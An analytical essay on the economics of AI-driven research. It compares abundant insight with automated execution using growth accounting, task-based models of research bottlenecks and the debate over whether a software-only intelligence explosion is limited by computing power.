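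The comparison group was 31,142 subfields around similar stars who were still alive. Matched subfields centred on papers from the same journal and year, with similar numbers of authors and citations, and their stars differed in age by no more than five years. The two groups had followed similar paths before the deaths, so any later difference was probably due to the deaths.

After a star died, former co-authors published 20.7 per cent less in the subfield than they otherwise would have, and other scientists published 8.6 per cent more. Total output rose by 5.2 per cent, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Scientists who had never worked with the star published 38 per cent more papers that ranked in the top one per cent by citations, but no more in the bottom quarter. Most of the growth came from papers that did not build on the star's work, and the newcomers tended to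 be from other fields.

Scientists capable of excellent work on the subject were already available, so a shortage of talent does not explain this pattern. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used control over grants or journals to keep competitors out. They concluded that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leading figure. Fewer outsiders entered where the star's close collaborators could limit access to funding or publication.

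Funding shifted along with the researchers. The stars had received an average of $16.6 million in NIH grants over their careers. After a star died, the number of NIH grants supporting papers in the subfield fell by 23 per cent for former co-authors and rose by about 12 per cent for everyone else. Some newcomers may have had their ideas for years and only then found the funds to pursue them.

The findings on the German dismissals and the American deaths are compatible. A German university that lost a tenth of its scientists under a dictatorship could not easily replace them, while a small American subfield that lost one person had thousands of able biologists in nearby fields. The newcomers to the subfield may also have neglected other subjects, so science as a whole may not have gained. Neither event produced the large increase in the total supply of talent that Amodei's claim is about. But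 the deaths suggest that established fields can leave much existing talent unused.

### Where abundant genius would be most useful

If AI did make talent abundant, organisations would have to decide what to use it for. *Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models that decision mathematically, starting from Amodei's "country of geniuses". In the model, routine workers apply existing knowledge, like a junior doctor working through a standard diagnosis or a programmer using a known algorithm. Geniuses create new knowledge for each question they receive.

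The model places all questions on a line of length 1, with a known answer only at the midpoint. The distance d of a question from the midpoint therefore runs from 0 to 0.5. A routine worker uses the known answer as a guess, and the expected squared error of the guess grows in proportion to d. An exact answer is worth 1, errors reduce this value, and no answer is worth 0. On average a routine answer is then worth

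1 − d/q

where q is the distance at which a guess is no better than silence. Beyond q, routine workers give no answer. A genius always finds the exact answer but needs more effort as the question gets further from what is known. A genius's answer is worth

1 − ηd²

where η measures how costly that effort is. With q = 0.25 and η = 2, the values are as follows.

| Distance d | Routine worker | Genius | Genius's lead |
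|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The genius's lead over routine workers is largest at 0.25, where routine workers have to give up. Up to that point, their answers lose value quickly while the genius's effort is still small, so the lead widens. Beyond it, routine workers contribute nothing, but the genius's effort keeps rising, so the lead narrows. A manager with only a few geniuses should therefore give them questions at the edge of what routine workers can answer before giving them the most remote ones.

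The lead peaks exactly at the edge if η is no more than 1/(2q²), which is 8 in this example. If η is larger, meaning that effort becomes burdensome faster, the lead peaks at a shorter distance, on questions that routine workers can still answer, though badly.

Agrawal and colleagues then add an unlimited supply of AI geniuses that work like human ones but may need more effort, with a cost parameter η_AI at least as high as η. In the short run, routine workers stay on the questions they already handle. AI takes over the nearer questions that human geniuses used to answer, along with questions that nobody had time for. Human geniuses move to the most remote questions, where their advantage over AI is greatest. If η_AI is 3, a human answer is worth 0.09 more than an AI answer at a distance of 0.3 and 0.25 more at a distance of 0.5.

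In the long run, managers reassign everyone, and AI replaces routine workers completely if η_AI is no more than 1/q², which is 16 here. With η_AI at 3, an AI answer at a distance of 0.1 is worth 0.97 and a routine one 0.6. Even with η_AI at 20, routine workers would keep only the questions at distances between 0.2 and 0.25. AI would take the easiest questions, those closest to known answers, because even an inefficient genius needs little effort there, while a routine guess already contains some error.

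Complete replacement depends on assuming that an AI answer has no price beyond this effort. If each AI answer cost 0.1 more than a routine answer, and η_AI were 3, routine workers would keep the questions within about 0.025 of the known answer. The model also assumes that the manager knows in advance how far each question lies from existing knowledge. In real research, judging that distance takes taste and often guesswork.

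A simplification that matters more for Amodei's argument is that, in the model, a genius's answer to one question never makes neighbouring questions easier. CRISPR was valuable mainly because thousands of other researchers could use it. The model therefore can't be used to estimate how much faster science would go with more talent. In the model, AI first answers questions that people had left alone and takes over routine knowledge work later, which differs from the order Erdil and Barnett expect. The model's order depends on AI arriving with a genius's abilities and on organisations being slow to reassign their staff.

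## Would automating ordinary labour add more than automating research?

Erdil and Barnett argue in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI that because research employs few people, even an unlimited supply of geniuses might add less to the economy than machines that could do everyone else's work. They are responding to Amodei and two other heads of AI companies. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said that AI could cure all diseases and "solve energy", and Sam Altman of OpenAI has written that its impact on scientific progress may "surpass everything else". Erdil and Barnett think that nobody has supported this view with a rigorous economic argument, and that the statistics on past growth are evidence against it.

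### How much past growth came from research

Economists divide growth in output per hour of work into three parts:

growth in output per hour = contribution of capital + contribution of skills + growth in total factor productivity

Capital contributes when each hour of work has more equipment, buildings or software behind it, which economists call capital deepening. To calculate the contribution, statisticians multiply the growth of capital per hour by capital's share of total costs. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), capital per hour in American private business outside farming grew by 2.5 per cent a year between 1987 and 2025. Capital's share was a little over a third, so this growth added about 0.9 percentage points a year to output per hour. Changes in the education and experience of the workforce added 0.3 points. Total factor productivity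 is whatever remains, which was another 0.9 points. (The total was 2.0; the parts add up to slightly more because of rounding.)

Output per hour grew by 1.9 per cent a year from 1988 to 2022. Erdil and Barnett cite the bureau's estimate that research and development (R&D) paid for by private firms contributed about 0.2 points of this. For public research, they cite *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023), which attributes a quarter of the growth in total factor productivity to it, also about 0.2 points. Private and public research together then explain about 0.4 points, roughly a fifth of the growth in output per hour. Erdil and Barnett attribute about half of the growth to capital deepening, and much of the rest to better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

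They find the same pattern in spending. The United States invests about $5 trillion a year in capital and $1 trillion in private research, and by their figures capital deepening contributed five times as much to growth as private research did. This match provides less support than it seems to, because it assumes that returns to both kinds of spending diminish equally fast, and because firms base their research spending on what they themselves expect to earn from it, which can be much less than the whole economy gains.

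The estimate for private research also needs correcting, because it measures only the benefits that spill over to other firms, as the bureau explains in its *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) to Private Nonfarm Business Sector*. The accounts include the direct returns to the firm that did the research, about 0.1 points a year, as part of capital. The December 2025 version of Fieldhouse and Mertens's paper lowers public research's share of productivity growth from a quarter to a fifth, which still rounds to 0.2 points.

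| Percentage points a year | Erdil and Barnett's figures | Newer figures with direct returns |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per hour | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Private research, benefits to other firms | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Private research, benefits to its owner | counted as capital | 0.1 |
| Public research | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| All research | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Research as a share of growth | about a fifth | about a quarter |

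The figure for public research comes from Fieldhouse and Mertens, who examined all the major postwar changes in the research budgets of five federal agencies. They used only the changes that economic conditions were unlikely to have caused, because governments may spend more on research when the economy is strong, which would make research look more productive than it is. After civilian research budgets increased, business productivity rose slowly, and the effect became clear only after 8 to 15 years. They estimate a return of 140 to 210 per cent, far above their estimates for roads and other public infrastructure. However, most of the extra civilian money went to NASA, so the estimate depends heavily on one very unusual programme.

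Civilian public research can have a high return and still explain little of past growth because there has been so little of it. The accumulated stock averaged only 3.9 per cent of a year's national output. We therefore can't infer from research's share of past growth what a large increase in research would achieve.

### The elasticities for labour and research

Erdil and Barnett use output elasticities to estimate the effect of such an addition. They put the elasticity for labour at 0.6 and for research at about a fifth of that, or 0.12, so one per cent more research would raise output by 0.12 per cent. They also point out that the country spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. They conclude that the best way to create economic value is to automate whatever the economy currently pays most for.

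They also consider a much more favourable estimate for research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much progress each researcher produces. Doubling the density of computer chips at the usual pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Other fields show a similar decline, and a 2017 draft of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* describes it with the equation

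growth rate of A = αA^(−β) × S

Here A is the level of productivity, S is the amount of research, α is a constant, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as productivity rises. For A to grow at a steady rate, S must grow β times as fast. A lasting one per cent increase in research therefore raises productivity by 1/β per cent in the long run, or about 0.3 per cent using the draft's estimate of 3.4 for β in the whole US economy.

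This calculation attributes all growth in total factor productivity to research. Erdil and Barnett call that assumption unsupported, but they note that even an elasticity of 0.3 is only half that of labour. They argue that broad automation would add more than automating research on either figure.

### Where would additional AI workers add most?

The elasticities compare equal percentage increases, but one per cent of the general workforce is far more people than one per cent of researchers. If there are 20 general workers for each researcher, one additional researcher adds as much as four additional general workers at a research elasticity of 0.12, and as much as ten at 0.3. Erdil and Barnett's ranking could therefore change if the number of AI workers were limited.

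Their own numbers allow a simple illustration. Suppose that AI workers are exactly as productive as people, and that all of them go either into general work or into research. Let x be the number of AI workers divided by the number of people in general work. Output is then multiplied by

(1 + x)^0.6 if they all do general work

(1 + 20x)^0.12 if they all do research

If AI workers equal 5 per cent of the general workforce (x = 0.05), they raise output by about 3 per cent when they do general work. If they do research instead, they double the research workforce, which raises output by about 9 per cent, or 23 per cent if the elasticity is 0.3. The table shows output as a multiple of today's.

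| AI workers relative to the general workforce | All in general work | All in research, elasticity 0.12 | All in research, elasticity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.03 | 1.09 | 1.23 |
| 25% | 1.14 | 1.24 | 1.71 |
| 100% | 1.52 | 1.44 | 2.49 |
| 1,800% | 5.85 | 2.03 | 5.85 |

At Erdil and Barnett's preferred elasticity estimate of 0.12, general work becomes the better use of AI workers once they number about three quarters of the human workforce. At the more favourable estimate of 0.3, this happens only when there are 18 times as many AI workers as people. Their conclusion therefore fails while AI workers are scarce. It holds once they become plentiful on the preferred estimate, but on the other only once they far outnumber people.

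AI workers could be split between research and general work. With an elasticity of 0.12, the best plan is to put them all into research until the number of researchers has quadrupled, which takes AI workers equal to 15 per cent of the general workforce. After that, five out of every six additional AI workers should do general work. With an elasticity of 0.3, the number of researchers should first rise tenfold, and then two out of every three additional AI workers should do general work. On both estimates, most AI workers would end up in ordinary jobs if there were enough of them, as Erdil and Barnett expect.

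These results depend on strong assumptions. The elasticities stay constant even in the last row of the table, where research labour grows more than 300-fold, far beyond anything economists have observed. Capital is fixed. Research labour also stands for all the inputs to research, which assumes that every AI researcher comes with the laboratory space and computing power that experiments require. Erdil and Barnett expect shortages of computing power to limit AI research in particular, which would make the figures for research too high.

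The table also leaves out how long the long-run levels take to reach. An additional warehouse worker or accountant raises output at once, but research takes time to do so. If the amount of research in the equation above doubles and then keeps growing by 5.3 per cent a year, the pace needed to keep economic growth steady according to the 2017 draft, productivity eventually ends up 23 per cent higher than it would have been. After 13 years, it has made only a little over half of that gain. A government or company that wanted results within a few years would have reason to put fewer AI workers into research than the table suggests.

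The elasticity also varies widely between fields. The 2017 draft gives a β of 0.2 for computer chips, compared with 3.4 for the economy as a whole and between 4.5 and 7.2 for corn. Chip research has needed ever more people mainly because the field has advanced so quickly, and a given percentage increase in research has brought far more technical progress in chips than in farming. AI systems doing research in fields like chips might therefore achieve more than the average implies, provided that the products were valuable to the rest of the economy.

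Companies might not follow any of these plans. As Erdil and Barnett stress, most of the benefits of research go to someone other than the firm that paid for it. A company that rents out AI workers earns more where customers can keep the gains, which favours accounting and customer service over basic biology. The essay may therefore be right that AI companies will earn most of their revenue from ordinary work, even when additional research would do more for the economy. But it treats the work that earns the most revenue as if it also did the most for the economy.

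### What the growth figures leave out

Critics of the essay have argued that such accounts underestimate research because its benefits spread widely. The official estimate includes an allowance for these spillovers, but it depends on a guess about their size. In one version of its calculations, the Bureau of Labor Statistics assumed a 30 per cent return on private research. If the true spillovers were twice the official figure, private research would contribute 0.2 points more, and research's share of growth would rise from a quarter to about a third.

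Erdil and Barnett accept that the data may understate the effect of research. They also accept that researchers may duplicate one another's work, which would lead firms to spend little on research even if its total contribution was large. But they find it hard to believe that research explains most of the growth in total factor productivity, because productivity varies between places and periods for many other reasons. Factories in poor countries have access to the same published science as those in rich ones and still produce much less per worker. This is a good reply to the claim that research explains nearly all productivity growth, but it does less to settle whether the right share is a quarter or two fifths.

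A more basic objection is that growth accounts treat capital deepening and research as separate sources of growth, although much of the new capital would not exist without research. Of the 0.9 percentage points a year that capital contributed between 1987 and 2024, the Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes 0.3 to computers, communications gear and similar equipment, and another 0.2 to software and other intellectual property, excluding research. Businesses' stock of computers grew by 14.3 per cent a year, while their stock of buildings and other structures grew by 1.5 per cent. Much of the growth in computers came from better machines, since statisticians count a faster computer as more capital. Some of the growth that the accounts credit to investment therefore came from research on chips and software.

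Research also makes investment in ordinary capital worthwhile. In the standard growth model, published by Robert Solow in 1956, better technology raises the return on new machines, so firms buy more of them until the ratio of capital to output returns to its original level. If labour's elasticity is 0.6 and capital's is 0.4, one per cent more productivity eventually raises output by 1/0.6, or about 1.7 per cent. By this reckoning, the 0.4 percentage points that Erdil and Barnett attribute to research become almost 0.7, about a third of the growth in output per hour.

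But the same mechanism also strengthens the case for general automation, because AI workers in ordinary jobs would make new machines and buildings more profitable. Once capital has adjusted, the elasticity of labour rises from 0.6 to 1, and that of research from 0.12 to 0.2. Labour's elasticity is still five times as large, so general work overtakes research at the same points in the illustration. The objection is right about the past but has little effect on the comparison between the two uses of AI.

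Erdil and Barnett rely on this kind of feedback themselves. They expect a vastly larger economy to reinvest its output in capital and to learn by doing, and they think growth could reach ten times today's rate or more. But if additional workers and machines only repeated known procedures, each would eventually add less, so growth from even broad automation depends on continuing improvements.

Other critics say the essay measures the wrong thing. Suppose a cheap pill replaced a treatment that cost $100,000. Patients would live longer, but measured output might fall, because gross domestic product (GDP) records what people pay for medicine rather than what their health is worth to them. When Hassabis talks about curing all diseases, he is probably thinking of the benefit to patients. Automating ordinary work can also bring benefits that GDP leaves out, such as more free time, but these seem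 unlikely to match the value of a cure for cancer.

Research may also matter as a source of power. The first country to automate the design of chips, weapons or cyberattacks might gain more influence than one whose shops and offices became more efficient, even if its own economy grew more slowly. The evidence on public research is compatible with this. Fieldhouse and Mertens found little sign that military research raised business productivity within 15 years, yet governments have kept paying for it, presumably because they value something that growth accounts do not measure.

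Barnett has answered his critics by narrowing the claim. He holds that automating research alone would raise economic output by significantly less than automating the rest of labour, not that technological progress matters less than other sources of value. He adds that technological progress depends on work outside research, which builds infrastructure, supplies tools and puts new products into use. In the Epoch AI essay, he and Erdil even predict that AI will speed up science mainly through such work after it has learned to do research. His answer does not rebut the objections about health and power, since both concern value that does not appear in output.

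### Research spending is a poor measure of insight

Much research spending pays for execution, so the dispute over research and general labour is not quite the same as the dispute over insight and execution. Fieldhouse and Mertens report that since the war American businesses have spent 0.97 per cent of GDP on development, which turns existing knowledge into new or better products, and only 0.14 per cent on basic research. More than half of the government's research money has also gone to development. An AI that took over all of this work would spend much of its time on engineering and testing.

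Insight often comes from people who do no formal research. Tamay Besiroglu, who founded the company Mechanize with Erdil to automate all work, compares talk of an "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". In *AGI is still 30 years away*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he says engines were only one of many changes that had to happen together, including the growth of cities and changes in farming, transport, law and finance. This is a good argument against explaining everything by a single input. But Besiroglu describes these changes as innovations, and many of them began with someone's new idea. In growth accounts, most of these ideas would fall under sources other than research.

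If research spending measures insight poorly, more direct evidence has to come from cases where execution improved but the stock of ideas stayed the same.

### What better administration achieves

An experiment on management comes close to such a case. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013), in *Does Management Matter?*, gave randomly chosen Indian textile plants free advice from consultants and compared them with a control group. The consultants introduced practices already standard elsewhere, such as recording defects and tracking yarn stocks. In the first year, productivity rose by 17 per cent through better quality, greater efficiency and smaller inventories. Within three years the firms had also opened more plants.

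The plants in Bloom and colleagues' experiment became more productive without inventing anything, and total factor productivity in the United States takes more than 17 years to grow by as much at its recent pace. The experiment therefore supports Erdil and Barnett's view that management and the spread of existing knowledge matter a great deal. However, the gain was a one-off, because a plant that has caught up with best practice can't catch up again. The sample was also small, at 28 plants in 17 firms, and a 2011 draft of *Does Management Matter?* put the gain at 11 per cent.

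The main reason the owners had not adopted these profitable practices earlier was that they lacked information. Competition had not driven the badly managed firms out of business because the better ones had too little managerial time to expand. An AI system that gave good advice and took over part of a manager's workload might ease both problems, at least in firms as far behind as these were. The experiment can't show whether owners would follow a machine's advice as they followed advice from consultants who visited the factory.

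The practices also proved hard to keep up. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) found that the plants had dropped about half of them nine years after the experiment. The most common explanations were that managers had left and that directors were short of time. The treated plants still used more of the practices than the control plants, and a 2018 version by Bloom and colleagues reports that they also still performed better. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few had spread to other firms, even though the knowledge was not secret. Having the information was evidently not enough without somebody who had time to act on it.

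Researchers also do administrative work. The Epoch AI essay's list of medical scientists' tasks, for example, includes applying for grants and conferring with health departments about safety standards. Suppose, for illustration, that such work takes up 44 per cent of a scientist's time.

If AI did half of this work and scientists spent all the hours they saved on research, research would rise from 56 to 78 per cent of their time. Research hours would increase by 39 per cent without any additional scientists. This would appear in growth accounts as a gain from research, although the AI had contributed only routine labour.

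The actual gain would probably be smaller. The 44 per cent is an assumption, and many researchers may have much less paperwork. Some of the administrative time also involves scientific thought, because writing a proposal requires deciding what to study and why. And if every applicant can write proposals faster, agencies may receive more of them for the same funding, and scientists would have to spend some of the time they saved reviewing one another's proposals.

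## How much faster can progress go if only one input becomes abundant?

Even if AI does all of a scientist's paperwork, the scientist still has to wait for cells to grow. Amodei lists the speed of the outside world as one of five limits on intelligence.

Cells, animals and hardware take time to respond, and scientists often have to run experiments one after another because each builds on the last. Some fields also lack data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Some systems are chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than today's computers can. People also impose limits through laws, habits and the refusal to cause harm. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear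 has reduced the benefits of nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators. Finally, the laws of physics set a minimum energy for each bit a computer erases.

Extra staff and equipment could relieve some of these limits, for example by collecting more data or running experiments side by side, but they can't change the laws of physics. Amodei also expects intelligence to get around many of the limits in time. An AI might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, or improve the system of clinical trials. He writes that how fast this happens, and in what order, matters most. He judges this field by field, while economists have tried to calculate how much the remaining limits would matter.

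### Research as a list of tasks

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a list of necessary tasks, some done by people and others by machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. Three quantities determine how much AI speeds up research: the share of tasks that machines do, how well they do them, and a parameter θ (theta) for how much a weak task holds back the rest.

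If r is the output of each task, the pace of progress is proportional to

(average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

When θ is 1, this is an ordinary average, and high output on one task makes up for low output on another. When θ is −1, it is the harmonic mean, in which the smallest values count most. If two tasks each start with an output of 1 and one improves without limit, the ordinary average also rises without limit, but the harmonic mean stays below 2.

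A θ of −1 fits a project whose steps happen one after another. A step done at speed r takes time 1/r, and the project's total time is the sum of these times. Computer scientists use a formula of this kind, Amdahl's law, to work out how much speeding up one component speeds up a whole system.

Suppose that AI makes some tasks free and instant and leaves the others as they were. With θ at −1, Jones's results can all be written as

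speed-up = 1/u²

where u is the share of today's research spending that goes to the tasks AI leaves unchanged. If a third of spending went to tasks that are now free, u is two thirds. In the model, a laboratory that spends its budget well also spends a third of its time on those tasks. The project therefore takes two thirds as long, which makes it 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory can then move the money it has saved to the remaining tasks and do them 1.5 times as fast as well. Together, the two effects make progress 2.25 times as fast.

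Jones starts from a third because labour accounts for about two thirds of research spending in American and international statistics. Much of the rest pays for buildings, materials and instruments that AI cannot replace, so he also considers a case in which AI does only half the tasks that machines do now.

| AI becomes infinitely good at | Share of spending on other tasks (u) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
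| Half of the tasks machines do now | 5/6 | 1.44 |
| All the tasks machines do now | 2/3 | 2.25 |
| Those, plus 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 4 |
| Those, plus 50% of human tasks | 1/3 | 9 |
| Those, plus 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 225 |

These are upper limits, since no machine is infinitely good. Jones also works out what it would take to make progress ten times as fast, an acceleration comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Assuming that machines already do half of all research tasks, he finds that AI would have to take over slightly more than half of the tasks that people do now, however good it was at them. If AI took over 60 per cent of the human tasks, machines would have to become about 100 times as productive as they are now, but at 80 per cent about ten times would be enough. If machines took over every task but stayed at their present average productivity, progress would be only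 2.25 times as fast.

Amodei's tenfold acceleration in biology therefore depends on what counts as AI taking over a task. His virtual biologist can tell a human assistant which cells to culture, but in Jones's model, culturing them is still a human task. Erdil and Barnett list 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judge that only six require abstract reasoning alone. If all 14 cost the same and AI became infinitely good at those six and at everything machines do now, research would go just under seven times as fast. Reaching ten times would require robots, or at least fewer experiments. Jones sees far more room for acceleration in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, than in drug development or particle physics.

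The speed-ups are also only the initial effect, because further improvement becomes harder as productivity rises. A 2017 estimate for the US economy by Bloom, Jones and colleagues implies that a one-time, permanent 2.25-fold increase in research effectiveness would eventually make productivity about 27 per cent higher than otherwise, and a 25-fold increase would make it about 2.6 times as high.

Even small accelerations in growth are worth having if they last. Jones compares growth of 1.8 per cent a year, roughly the pace since 1870, with growth of 2.6 per cent. After 150 years, living standards would be about 15 times as high as today's at the slower rate and almost 50 times as high at the faster one.

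### How strong are the bottlenecks?

The main evidence for θ comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones, which estimated how different people's contributions combine into a result across hundreds of scientific and technological fields. θ was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median one.

This supports the idea that weak contributions drag down strong ones, but it is indirect evidence about AI because, as Jones acknowledges, the study compared people with other people rather than with machines. The differences between human researchers are also tiny compared with the improvements he considers, and a formula that works for ordinary teams may fail when one member becomes a million times as productive.

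Jones also argues from history. A computer can now invert a large matrix in a minute, which would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists' progress in understanding the economy has not sped up by anything like as much. Telescopes and microscopes have improved on human eyesight almost without limit, also without an explosion of progress. These examples are good evidence against θ being near zero or positive, but weaker evidence that it is −1 rather than somewhat closer to zero. If calculation once took up 5 per cent of an economist's costs, making it free would make research 1.1 times as fast with θ at −1 and 1.3 times as fast with θ at −0.25. These two speedups would be hard to tell apart in the history of economics.

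The difference matters a great deal when AI takes over most of the work. For other negative values of θ, the formula becomes

speed-up = (1/u)^(1 − 1/θ)

so the exponent is 2 when θ is −1 and 3 when it is −0.5.

### Free insight compared with free execution

We can apply the formula to insight and execution once we assume how much of research each makes up. Suppose that insight is 20 per cent of a project's tasks, execution is 80 per cent, and every task costs the same. Suppose also that half of the execution is digital, which AI could do in a data centre, and half is physical.

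| What becomes free | θ = −2 | θ = −1 | θ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insight only (20%) | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Digital execution only (40%) | 2.2 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Insight and digital execution (60%) | 4.0 | 6.3 | 16 |
| All execution (80%) | 11 | 25 | 125 |

With θ at −1, unlimited insight would make the project about 1.6 times as fast, while unlimited execution would make it 25 times as fast. Execution has a large lead at every value of θ, but only because we assumed that it makes up four fifths of the work. If insight made up four fifths, the results would be reversed. Our figures for execution also include unlimited physical work, which a system in a data centre could not do. If AI can do only digital execution, its advantage over unlimited insight is much smaller, at 2.8 against 1.6.

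Insight and execution each become more valuable once the other is plentiful. With θ at −1, free insight speeds up an ordinary project by a factor of 1.6, and a project that already has free digital execution by a further factor of 2.25. A laboratory with cheap programmers and analysts would therefore gain more from a genius than one without them.

The calculation also depends on laboratories being able to buy as much insight as they want at a constant price. They may not be able to if, as Amodei believes, very few people can make great discoveries. Suppose that insight takes up 20 per cent of spending but half of the time, because nobody can hire more of the people who have it. Free insight would then double the pace by removing the wait, and spending the saved money on execution would speed that up by a quarter, so the project would go 2.5 times as fast. Free execution would only double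 the pace, since the saved money could not buy any more insight. The ranking is now reversed because talent is scarce, even though its share of spending is the same as before.

### Ideas that remove work

A more basic objection is that a good idea can make execution tasks unnecessary, which a fixed list of tasks cannot show. For example, developers who use the mRNA method no longer need the cell lines that older kinds of vaccine required. Amodei similarly hopes to replace animal experiments with cells in a dish.

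The same formula can be used to estimate how much this could matter, again assuming that insight is 20 per cent of the work and θ is −1. If AI made insight free and its better ideas also removed a quarter of the execution, 60 per cent of the original work would remain and the project would go 2.8 times as fast, compared with 1.6 times from free insight alone. If its ideas removed half of the execution, the project would go 6.3 times as fast. AI's ideas would have to remove three quarters of the execution to match the 25-fold speed-up from making all execution free.

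Ideas on that scale do occur, but not in every part of a project. The mRNA method saved many months of preparation, but Moderna still had to enrol 30,000 volunteers. AlphaFold replaced much laboratory work on protein shapes, but Jones regards it as a large gain in a narrow part of drug design that did little by itself to speed up the whole process. Removing the longest steps may take a different kind of idea, such as a measurement that predicts early whether a drug will work, and regulators would have to trust it.

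New tools also create work. In a discussion of Jones's paper, the economist Bronwyn Hall pointed out that computers transformed important tasks in particle physics, but people still do a large share of the research. The telescope ended guesswork about the planets and gave astronomers much more to observe. If ideas add tasks as often as they remove them, the fixed list may be a reasonable approximation on average, even though it is wrong about any particular discovery.

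Abundant execution can also replace insight. A laboratory that can test every compound in a library does not need a chemist to guess which one will work. Many of the recent improvements in training data for language models may have come from similar trial and error. So neither input is as indispensable as Jones's list makes it seem, and the objection doesn't settle the dispute in favour of insight.

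### Can AI research accelerate without more chips?

Companies may soon face the same problem in AI research. If AI systems could do the work of AI researchers, they might improve their own software, run more copies of themselves on the same chips, and use those copies to improve the software further. But researchers also need chips to test new methods, and better software does not increase the number of chips. Software improvements alone could therefore keep speeding up progress for long only if more thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power for experiments.

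In their Epoch AI essay, Erdil and Barnett doubt that a software-only explosion will happen. They say it would be about as likely as not if research effort were the only input, but they think experiments are needed as well. This is partly because AI is the software field in which experimental computing power and software efficiency have both grown fastest, each by three to four times a year. Programming libraries and AI coding tools had also taken over much of the labour in research without dramatically accelerating progress. Measurements of speed-ups inside AI companies have become available since the essay was written. Neither of the essay's observations shows that experiments are irreplaceable. Computing power and efficiency could have grown at the same pace because money was driving both, and Erdil and Barnett call their own evidence low in quality.

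Erdil and Barnett borrow a figure from American manufacturing, where one estimate puts the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. This elasticity is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when the inputs' relative price changes by one per cent. A value below 1 means that the inputs are complements. The elasticity equals 1/(1 − θ), where θ is Jones's parameter, so 0.7 corresponds to a θ of about −0.4. Erdil and Barnett conclude that, with such a value, a software-only explosion would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

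Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, sets out what different values would imply. If research effort and computing power have equal weight, and effort becomes unlimited while computing power stays fixed, the pace of software progress can rise by at most

2^(−1/θ)

| θ | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 |
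| −0.5 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 1,024 |
| 0 | no limit |

(With half of the work free and θ at −1, Jones's formula would give a speed-up of 4 rather than 2. Jones lets a laboratory spend its savings on the remaining tasks, whereas here nobody can buy more chips.)

Davidson thinks the values from other industries, which run from about −1.2 to −0.15, are too low for AI research. Economists estimated them from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also describe the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Davidson also finds the implied ceilings hard to believe. A value of −0.4 would mean that trillions of superintelligent researchers could make software progress only six times as fast as today. He thinks they could do better by designing better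 experiments, stopping bad ones early and making every part of the system more efficient. This argument is reasonable, but it rests on his intuition and on conversations with AI researchers, and a sceptic could accept the low ceiling.

His strongest reply is that researchers need experiments rather than computing power itself. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments with models of a given ability. The number of experiments, the supposedly fixed input, therefore grows as the software improves.

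Sceptics answer that the experiments that matter are close in size to the largest models, and become more expensive as those models grow. Davidson replies that progress in algorithms has not slowed over the past ten years, even though companies have been able to run fewer and fewer experiments at that scale. But developers also hired many more researchers over the same period, which could have hidden the effect of running fewer experiments. The transformer is another reason for caution about small experiments, because its advantage over older designs grew with scale.

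In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the substitution between computing power and staff directly. They collected data on staff, wages and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee, as we would expect if computing power can stand in for people. Their first estimate of the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, well above 1.

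They then replaced computing power with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models. The cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies did not shift their spending towards staff. They estimated the elasticity at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that no amount of thinking could replace a missing experiment.

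A choice of definition thus moves the answer from one extreme to the other. Both estimates rest on only 27 observations. For the second, Whitfill and Wu lacked figures for each company's research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing. On that assumption the number of large experiments never changes, so the data contain no variation in the input whose scarcity they wanted to study. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate uses somewhat better data but ignores the growing size of the experiments.

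Even if there is no ceiling, fixed computing power can stop the acceleration. When θ is 0, each doubling of research effort raises research output by the same proportion, but that proportion is smaller the more the output depends on computing power. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives computing power a weight of two thirds. This cuts the estimated returns to research effort to about a third, which is too low for progress to keep accelerating on its own. The post calls for replacing such guesses with experiments, such as randomly assigning computing budgets to researchers.

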